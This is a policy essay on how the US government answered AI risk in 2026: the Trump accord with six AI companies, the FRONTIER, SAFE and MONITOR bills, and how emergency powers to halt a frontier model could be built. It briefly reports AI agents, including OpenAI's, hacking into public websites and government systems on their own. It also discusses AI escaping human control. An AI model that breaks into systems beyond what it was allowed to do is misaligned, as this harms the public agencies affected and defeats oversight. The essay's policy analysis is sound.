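Several incidents had given members of Congress a reason to legislate. A July incident involving an OpenAI model prompted a House bill. In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed party leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal testing program, citing "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Democrats asked to delay the recess, but Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week break, which would last until after the midterm elections.

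On Monday, September 14, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little momentum for legislation among Senate Republicans the next day. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but was unsure it would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution ready for a vote. Several senators said their weekly party lunch had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

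Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed another executive order, which mainly changed official terminology. Federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The order put no new duties on companies.

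In a separate accord signed that day, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord carries no legal penalty, and Trump described it as "morally binding."

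The table compares the main executive measures.

| Measure | Date | What it covers | Legal basis | If a company does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order on model review | June 2 | Early government access to frontier models, if companies agree | President's general authority over agencies | No penalty |
| Letter to Anthropic | June 12 | Foreigners' access to two models | Export Control Reform Act | Fines and prison |
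| Order on terminology | September 29 | Wording of federal documents | President's general authority over agencies | Does not apply to companies |
| Accord with six companies | September 29 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Agreement | No penalty |

Only the letter to Anthropic had legal force against a company, and it applied to one company for 18 days.

### What the companies promised, and by when

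The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now oversees the accord. The charter it adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders warned companies that late notice of incidents "will not be tolerated." But according to the White House, they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting.

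The original accord had no dates, but on December 3 the task force and the companies added some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

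These dates make the accord easier to judge, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company could meet every deadline without making its models safer. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The officials and companies also had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), which drew on reporting by Semafor.

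If a company misses a deadline, the task force can complain publicly or press it in private. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might sue one that falsely advertised its compliance. But the law against deception would not make the company hire an auditor.

### The midterms and an emergency declared by a senator

Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January. Voters also approved 46 of 47 measures restricting the construction of data centers, which house the computers used for AI, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

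On December 2, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, called AI a national emergency in a Senate floor speech. Curi (2026) had reported the plan that morning in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*. Sanders is promoting a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and halt other advanced projects until stronger protections exist, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

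Sanders's speech had no legal effect. Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only a president can declare one. Even a presidential declaration, like Trump's in 2020, brings no dedicated money. But Sanders will be in the majority when he tries again.

That majority will not be enough by itself, because most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes. Any bill that has not become law by January 3 expires when the old Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

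### How long has Congress taken?

In 2020 Trump signed the CARES Act 14 days after declaring a national emergency. Congress passed no AI law in the 81 days after September 14, when Trump dismissed the warnings about AI and the House Democratic leader cited Trahan's bill as an example of his party's work. The next table counts from other starting points. Every figure is a minimum because Congress has still not acted.

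| Starting point | Date in 2026 | Days without a law by December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos | April 7 | 241 |
| Executive order on model review | June 2 | 185 |
| Commerce blocks two Anthropic models | June 12 | 175 |
| Trump and House Democrats respond to the warnings | September 14 | 81 |
| Six companies sign the accord | September 29 | 66 |
| Midterm elections | November 3 | 31 |
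| Sanders calls AI an emergency | December 2 | 2 |

The comparison between 81 days and 14 is less fair than it seems. The 14 days began when the president formally agreed that the country faced an emergency, whereas on September 14 the president denied that it faced one. The House was also away for about six of the weeks that followed. That absence was a choice, and is some evidence of how urgent House leaders thought the problem was. In March 2020, by contrast, members traveled back to Washington during a pandemic so that one objector could not stop the CARES Act.

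If the danger began with Mythos in April, the recognition lag had lasted 241 days by December 4, compared with 52 days for the pandemic. Those in power still had not agreed that there was an emergency, so the recognition lag was continuing and the legislative lag, strictly speaking, had not begun.

On June 2, Trump signed an order acknowledging that advanced AI raised new national security concerns. One could also date recognition to this order, which would make the recognition lag 56 days, almost the same as in 2020, and the legislative lag at least 185 days. But the order was mainly about computer security. Like the $8 billion relief law of early March 2020, it dealt with only a small version of the problem. By June, officials had accepted that AI could help hackers, but many still rejected the larger claim that it could escape human control.

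Implementation lag varied widely among the executive measures. The letter to Anthropic took effect in under seven hours. The review framework took at least two months to write. The first deadlines under the accord fall 93 days after the signing, which gives the companies far longer to hire an auditor than banks had to start making forgivable loans under the CARES Act.

The CARES Act may be the wrong comparison because it mostly spent money, while the main AI bills would mostly restrict an industry. Congress took 240 days to pass Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron's bankruptcy and 674 days to pass Dodd-Frank after Lehman's. Even counting from April, Congress has not been unusually slow by those standards, but that pace could still be too slow if AI is changing much faster than the problems those laws addressed.

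### Agreement about the danger, but not the remedy

Most of the public seems worried about AI. In a Politico poll that Giella cites, about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Gallup found that 70 percent opposed building AI data centers in their area. Transformer, the newsletter that published Hashim and his colleagues' article, reported, based on its own poll, that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down.

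Only the first of these results is directly about catastrophic risk. People can oppose a data center because of noise or electricity prices, so their opposition is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, and so are the ballot measures. The Transformer result comes closest to a remedy, but "slowing down" could mean anything from a short voluntary pause to Sanders's ban, and a voter might support one but oppose the other.

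Congress has held no vote on AI comparable to the House's 415–2 vote for emergency money in early March 2020, which showed that nearly every member accepted the need to act. In September Roll Call reported that none of the AI safety bills had a critical mass of support, and by December the leading proposals were still new bills or drafts.

Members who agree about the danger have proposed different answers. Hawley and Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced models, while Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to require a "kill switch." Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected Trump's word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to start by regulating itself. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to a light-touch approach and to any weak federal standard that overrode state laws.

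Congress has made some progress since then. Hashim and his colleagues describe three serious bills in December with a similar structure, including a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Two had no Republican supporters, and the third had one. The sponsors, nearly all Democrats, were converging on a remedy that Republicans had not yet agreed to.

### Cooperation, binding law and the fear of haste

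The administration argues that working with companies is faster and does less damage than regulating them, a case Vice President JD Vance made at the September event (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The record gives this argument some support. The task force got dates from six companies just over nine weeks after they signed the accord, while Congress passed no law. Voluntary terms are also easier to revise when the technology changes, and they impose no requirements on small firms that could not afford auditors.

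The administration's most effective action was its least cooperative. It stopped two models with an order that carried legal penalties. The voluntary review may have succeeded partly because of that threat. If so, its success is only a weak argument against binding rules.

Supporters of a statute mostly want to replace this mixture of favors and threats with something predictable. Hawley said he was glad the administration was testing models informally but wanted "a little more process around it" so that the testing would continue. The pandemic measures showed that a program dependent on an official's willingness can last for years or end in a day. Trahan wants the work done publicly in the Commerce Department "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus." Blumenthal and Hawley also told Senate leaders that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

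Anthropic, which had lost two models because of a letter, also asked for a law. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process" that was transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, according to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in predictable rules, and perhaps in rules that its smaller rivals would find expensive, but an arbitrary process is a problem even when a large company is the one objecting to it.

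Others worry more about getting the rules wrong. Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a similar argument in July after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that had largely caught up with American ones. He wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules" if the United States slows itself down.

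The block on Anthropic's models is probably the best evidence for this side. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those of other public models. He said almost nobody in the security industry saw a factual basis for the action. Stamos works for an AI security company, so he isn't neutral, but the government had published no evidence to counter his view. R Street adds that export controls work best on physical goods, which officials can count and track.

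But the executive made this mistake, if it was one, while acting within hours. A bill would at least give outside experts a chance to object before it took effect. Fear of haste is a strong argument against writing a statute in a weekend, but it is a weaker argument against starting hearings now. Barring a disaster, Congress has more time to draft an AI law than it had for the CARES Act, when a few extra days would probably have fixed several errors.

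### The conditions that made Congress fast in 2020

Several conditions that helped Congress pass the CARES Act were missing in the fall of 2026.

| | March 2020 | September to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President | Declared an emergency and sent his treasury secretary to negotiate | Called the alarm a hoax and preferred a voluntary accord |
| Visible harm | More than 3 million new unemployment claims in a week | AI agents hacking public websites and systems |
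| Main purpose of the bills | Spending | Restricting an industry |
| House | Members returned to vote | Six-week recess |
| Next federal election | Seven months away | Seven weeks away in September, two years away after November |
| Senate votes needed for most bills | 60 | 60 |

The president's position probably matters most. In 2020 Mnuchin could promise that Trump would sign what the leaders agreed on. Without such a promise in 2026, Republicans who vote for a strict AI bill risk a quarrel with their own president over a bill he may veto. Hawley, Tillis and Moran have been willing to disagree with him, but overriding a veto would take many more Republicans.

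The harm from AI in 2026 was also much less visible than the harm from the pandemic in March 2020. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to break into an Education Department website. These incidents are serious, but they did not put millions of voters out of work in a week. Members of Congress who blocked relief in 2020 could expect voters to notice within days, while members who left for six weeks in 2026 without passing an AI law could expect most voters to be focused on other issues.

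Senate leaders passed the CARES Act by giving each party expensive things it wanted. The obvious trade on AI is a federal safety standard in exchange for overriding state laws, since companies dislike having to comply with each state's law separately. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried a version of this trade with a bill that would have set federal duties for large developers and blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked the bill because it would have blocked state laws. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. As of December 4, Obernolte was still in talks with her but had not formally joined the revised bill.

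## What an AI law that could pass in weeks would need

Congress could pass an AI law within weeks of a disaster, but most of its provisions might not take effect for a year and a half. Hashim and colleagues found this weakness in the SAFE AI Act, which they consider the strongest of the three serious AI bills in Congress in December 2026. The draft, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders halting a dangerous model almost as soon as the president signed the bill, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later.

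The gap exists because safety standards need tests and trained examiners. An order to halt a model needs an official to sign it and legal criteria for issuing it, and Congress can supply both in a few pages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, points out that the blueprint's most important requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist. A legislator preparing for a crisis therefore has to get an emergency power ready to pass and shorten the time it takes to develop tests and train examiners.

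### Agreeing on the text beforehand

Bargaining over a bill to override state AI laws took far longer than the CARES Act took to go from first draft to signature. Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join the bill. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The two released a discussion draft in the summer of 2026 and introduced a different text, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It narrowed the override to three subjects, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of another revision, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

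The July text also needed proofreading. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, found broken cross-references and a list that ends in "and" with nothing after it. These errors are harmless in a draft, but loose drafting in the CARES Act weakened its watchdogs and led to a Supreme Court case over tribal aid.

Legislators can prepare either a comprehensive bill or a short emergency power. Most safety advocates want a comprehensive bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill. In September, while they were still preparing it, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask, at a minimum, for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They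 did not ask for an emergency power to halt a model. Standards and audits might prevent a disaster, while an order to halt a model usually comes after something has gone wrong.

But a short bill leaves less to argue about, and it has more Republican support than the rest of the agenda. Obernolte introduced the July FRONTIER Act, Maloy backs the SAFE draft, and Nathaniel Moran supports a shutdown bill by the Democrat Ted Lieu. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned his own "kill switch" bill in September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). However, members might pass the short bill, tell voters they have dealt with AI, and drop the rest. A sensible compromise is a single bill with the emergency power in its own title, which leaders could detach and pass alone if a crisis came before the whole bill passed.

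### Finding a bill to carry it

The annual defense bill is the usual vehicle for AI legislation. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and the 2025 bill created the Pentagon's committee on the future of AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed an amendment on AI security risks to the bill for 2027. But the defense bill usually becomes law in December, so it would be little help after a disaster in February.

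A shell bill like the one used to pass the CARES Act is available for most of a two-year Congress, but not at the start. Eleven AI bills cleared committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

In January 2027, the old bills will have expired, so leaders would have to start with a new one. Senate rules let them put a bill directly on the calendar, without sending it to a committee, after readings on two separate legislative days. The House can pass a bill after 40 minutes of debate and without amendments if two-thirds of those voting agree. Passing a separate AI bill, rather than adding a few pages to a defense bill, would also make it harder for a court to doubt that Congress meant to grant the power.

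### Who could halt a model

The table compares five bills. The first row follows the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The entries for the SAFE and MONITOR bills come from Hashim and colleagues, and the row on Lieu's bill draws on Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The last row describes the bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. A dash means the table gives no term, though the bill may have one.

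| Bill | Who may halt a model | On what finding | When the power starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | On signing | After 45 days, or 90 for a final order, which is renewable |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger, to block a release | Almost at once for emergency orders | — |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | None, since release needs prior approval | — | When the regulator approves the model |
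| Lieu's shutdown bill | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies | — | — |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nobody by order, since the bill itself bars release | The company has not cooperated with federal testing | Testing program due within 90 days | When the company cooperates; the program expires after seven years |

Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of these that would require the government to approve every advanced model before release. Under licensing, officials don't have to prove danger in a hurry, because the company has to wait for permission. But licensing also makes the regulator a bottleneck, and it does little about a model that a company uses only internally. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would force companies to submit to tests but would not by itself let officials block a model that did badly on them.

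An emergency order is better suited to a law that has to pass in weeks, provided Congress grants the power in plain words. The July text explicitly lets the secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. Internal use matters because the June letter to Anthropic dealt only with foreigners' access, and export controls would be a poor fit for a company whose American staff were using a dangerous model to build the next one. Unless the secretary provides otherwise, an order would also cover altered copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

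A looser clause allowing "other measures" would cover dangers nobody has foreseen, but the CDC relied on such a clause for its eviction ban and lost in court. Precise wording, however, can leave gaps. The July text covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, a dangerous new model could fall outside the law.

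Rep. Ted Lieu's bill would allow fines of up to $20 million a day, according to his office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*. The July FRONTIER text caps fines at $10 million per violation per day, or about $3.7 billion for a single violation lasting a year. It also allows up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully violates an order, which executives might fear more than the fines.

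### What should set the power off

The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending."

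The definition makes the scale of harm clear but gives no minimum probability. OpenAI's models hacked into outside systems on their own in July, and a secretary could plausibly argue that the incident qualified or that it didn't. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* similarly criticizes the federal and Californian proposals of November for assuming that someone will recognize a catastrophe in time.

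Congress could instead base the trigger on measured AI abilities. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI like those the government uses for nuclear sites and disease laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. Agencies would publish the levels within six months. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the Commerce Department's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), track how well AI systems can develop new ones. Those measurements could support a trigger for AI that improves itself, the danger that worries many researchers most.

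Published levels are harder for a president to abuse, and companies can plan for them. But they may not cover a danger nobody thought to test for, and a crisis might come during the six months it takes to write them. A reported incident is the most certain trigger, since nobody has to predict anything, but for some dangers it would come too late.

It makes sense to begin with the secretary's judgment and tie it to published tests as they become available. The July text partly does this by requiring the department to apply any relevant methods the secretary has published before it makes a final finding. But the section on emergency orders does not require the secretary to publish any, so a cautious official could avoid the constraint indefinitely. A six-month deadline for publishing them, as in the hazard-level proposal, would prevent that.

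### An agency that can act on the first day

The bills put different departments in charge. Homeland Security already defends civilian networks. The Energy Department has national laboratories experienced in classified weapons work. The National Security Agency already tests models' hacking ability under Trump's June order. The Commerce Department has CAISI and showed in June that it could stop a company within hours, though it has never published the evidence it acted on.

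The most important requirement for an emergency order is that the official who issues it already has the job when the law takes effect, as the commerce secretary does. But the July text requires the secretary to consult a new under secretary for AI security before issuing even a provisional order, and that post would be empty on the first day. The secretary could fill it without Senate confirmation, which is a weak arrangement for such a powerful regulator but useful in a crisis. A clause naming an acting official would prevent a lawsuit over whether the consultation took place.

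Money is a bigger problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill establishes the office in one line of definitions, with no funding and no special power to hire experts. The earlier draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay specialists above ordinary civil service rates. According to the post, CAISI probably would not have done the job well, since it had recently lost senior staff, but starting a new office would be slower still.

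Even the $100 million would have been only an authorization, which permits Congress to provide money later. A law meant to work at once should appropriate the money itself, as the CARES Act did. Fees on developers would spare taxpayers and might protect the office from annual budget fights, but officials would first have to write rules for collecting them. Fees would also make the regulator depend on the companies it regulates for its funding.

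Spending could also make the bill easier to pass. In 2020 Congress quickly required employers to offer sick leave because the government covered the cost. An AI bill could likewise pay for the first round of outside audits and for security repairs at the public agencies and hospitals most exposed to AI-assisted hacking.

### One law, signed on January 15, 2027

Suppose the new Congress spends its first two weeks passing a law that combines the emergency power and rulemaking deadlines from the July FRONTIER Act with the 18-month delay from the SAFE draft. The president signs it on Friday, January 15, 2027, and the commerce secretary orders a company to take a model offline the same day. The table shows the latest date for each step if the company contests the order.

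| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 15, 2027 | The order takes effect when the company receives it |
| January 25, 2027 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| February 24, 2027 | Last day for the secretary to decide after the hearing |
| March 1, 2027 | The provisional order expires if no final order has replaced it |
| May 25, 2027 | A final order issued on February 24 expires unless the secretary renews it |
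| July 14, 2027 | Rules for company safety plans and outside auditors are due |
| July 15, 2028 | Most other duties begin |

The emergency power would take effect on the first day, but the main duties would begin only after 547 days. The slowest of the four large CARES Act programs took 38 days to make its first payments, which people at the time considered slow.

Whether 547 days is too long depends on how fast AI improves. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its estimates on November 10, 2026. The forecasters who wrote that update all now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028 between 35 and 65 percent. If they are right, this law's main duties would start at least six months after the change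 it was meant to control.

Google DeepMind's experience suggests Congress would have more time. In October the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But this is one company's account of itself, and The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, considered AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains. Even at a steady pace, 18 months is more than twice the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the December bills.

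A shorter wait would be valuable however that disagreement is settled. The CARES Act required the Small Business Administration to write loan rules within 15 days and exempted it from the usual public notice. The July FRONTIER text requires ordinary notice and comment for every rule. Congress could instead let the Commerce Department issue temporary rules at once and take comments afterward. The loan rules of April 2020 confused many borrowers, so the temporary AI rules should be few and should expire when the permanent ones are ready.

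Congress could also make each company's own standards legally binding immediately, with penalties for breaking them, until the government writes better ones. Under the voluntary accord, six companies are due to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. Companies might respond by promising less, so the law should bar them from weakening their standards without permission. Even a weak promise would then be enforceable about 17 months before the SAFE draft's main duties would take effect.

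### The case against standby powers

If a law let the president halt AI models, he could use that power against a company that had offended him. The worry is reasonable, given how the Pentagon and the Commerce Department have treated Anthropic. Trump's tariffs show how a president can stretch an emergency statute to cover a long-standing problem.

Under the July text, the secretary must explain an order in writing, state what would end it, and lift it once the danger has passed. Congress gets a copy within three days. At a hearing, the government has to prove its case. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) stresses that no other federal official, including the president, could use any other route to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

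That last limit is incomplete, because an official could still cite espionage or trade as the reason for an export-control letter. The June letter might well have survived on that basis. But a broader ban on other routes could leave the government unable to respond to a danger that did not fit the definition. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) mainly criticizes a draft that Anthropic circulated in October for arguably making it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. According to The Next Web, the draft would have required officials to first persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

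Going to court first gives a company the best protection against a mistake, but it takes time. The July text goes too far the other way by barring courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. The Commerce Department's block on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this bill a similar order could begin and end without a judge examining the evidence. A better rule would let the order take effect at once and require a judge to review it within two weeks, in private if the evidence is secret. Federal courts already apply a similar limit to emergency restraining orders issued without hearing the other side, which normally expire after 14 days unless the judge extends them.

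The best-supported objection is that emergencies never end. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 after a Senate committee found that four old emergencies, the earliest from 1933, were still in force. Under the Act, an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress must consider ending it every six months. Originally, the two chambers could end an emergency without the president's consent. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot cancel executive action that way, and in 1985 Congress switched to joint resolutions, which a president can veto.

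Congress first sent a president one of these resolutions in 2019, when 59 senators, 12 of them Republicans, voted to end the emergency Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed it, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Presidents have kept dozens of other emergencies in effect by renewing them each year.

The July FRONTIER text improves on this, since each renewal requires a new finding about current facts and the company can challenge it in court. But the secretary can renew an order every 90 days without limit, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority to stop the renewals over a president's veto. The section-by-section summary also lists no sunset for the power itself.

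### Renewal and guaranteed votes

Congress can make an emergency measure expire unless both chambers vote to continue it. The 1974 trade law that Trump turned to after his first tariffs were struck down, for example, limits tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them. Several proposals to reform the National Emergencies Act would do the same for emergency declarations, usually after 30 days.

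If an order expires without a vote in Congress, a dangerous model could come back online because Congress failed to act. In 2020 unemployed workers lost their $600 supplement because Congress could not agree on an extension, and the consequences here could be worse. For an order against a single model, requiring a court's continuing approval is probably safer, because a judge has to decide one way or the other. Congress should put a sunset of two or three years on the power as a whole, which would give members a chance to correct mistakes and update the triggers. A failure to renew the power would be less likely to coincide with a particular emergency.

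A deadline works better with a guaranteed vote. Fast-track rules typically limit the time a committee can hold a measure, cap debate, forbid amendments and let a simple majority in the Senate decide. The 2008 bank rescue included such rules for the second half of its $700 billion, which the Treasury could spend unless Congress blocked it within 15 days. President George W. Bush asked for the money on January 12, 2009, and the Senate voted 52–42 three days later not to block it.

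However, each chamber can change its own rules, so a fast track lasts only as long as a majority wants it. In March 2025, House Republicans avoided a vote on the emergency behind some of Trump's tariffs by adopting a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days for that purpose. This tactic can help leaders preserve a power that continues until Congress objects, but not one that expires unless Congress votes to extend it.

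Fast-track rules could also help pass the emergency law itself. The Senate could agree now that an AI bill with a particular text would get a final vote within two days of a presidential declaration. Letting the bill pass by a simple majority would be quickest, but the minority would have little reason to give up the kind of leverage Democrats used in March 2020.

When the Senate finally passed the CARES Act, it kept the 60-vote threshold but gave up the waiting periods. A standing order could make the same compromise. It would preserve the minority's protection while stopping a single senator from delaying a widely supported bill by a week. Adopting the order would take broad support, which should be easier to find before a crisis, when neither party knows what it would lose under the bill.
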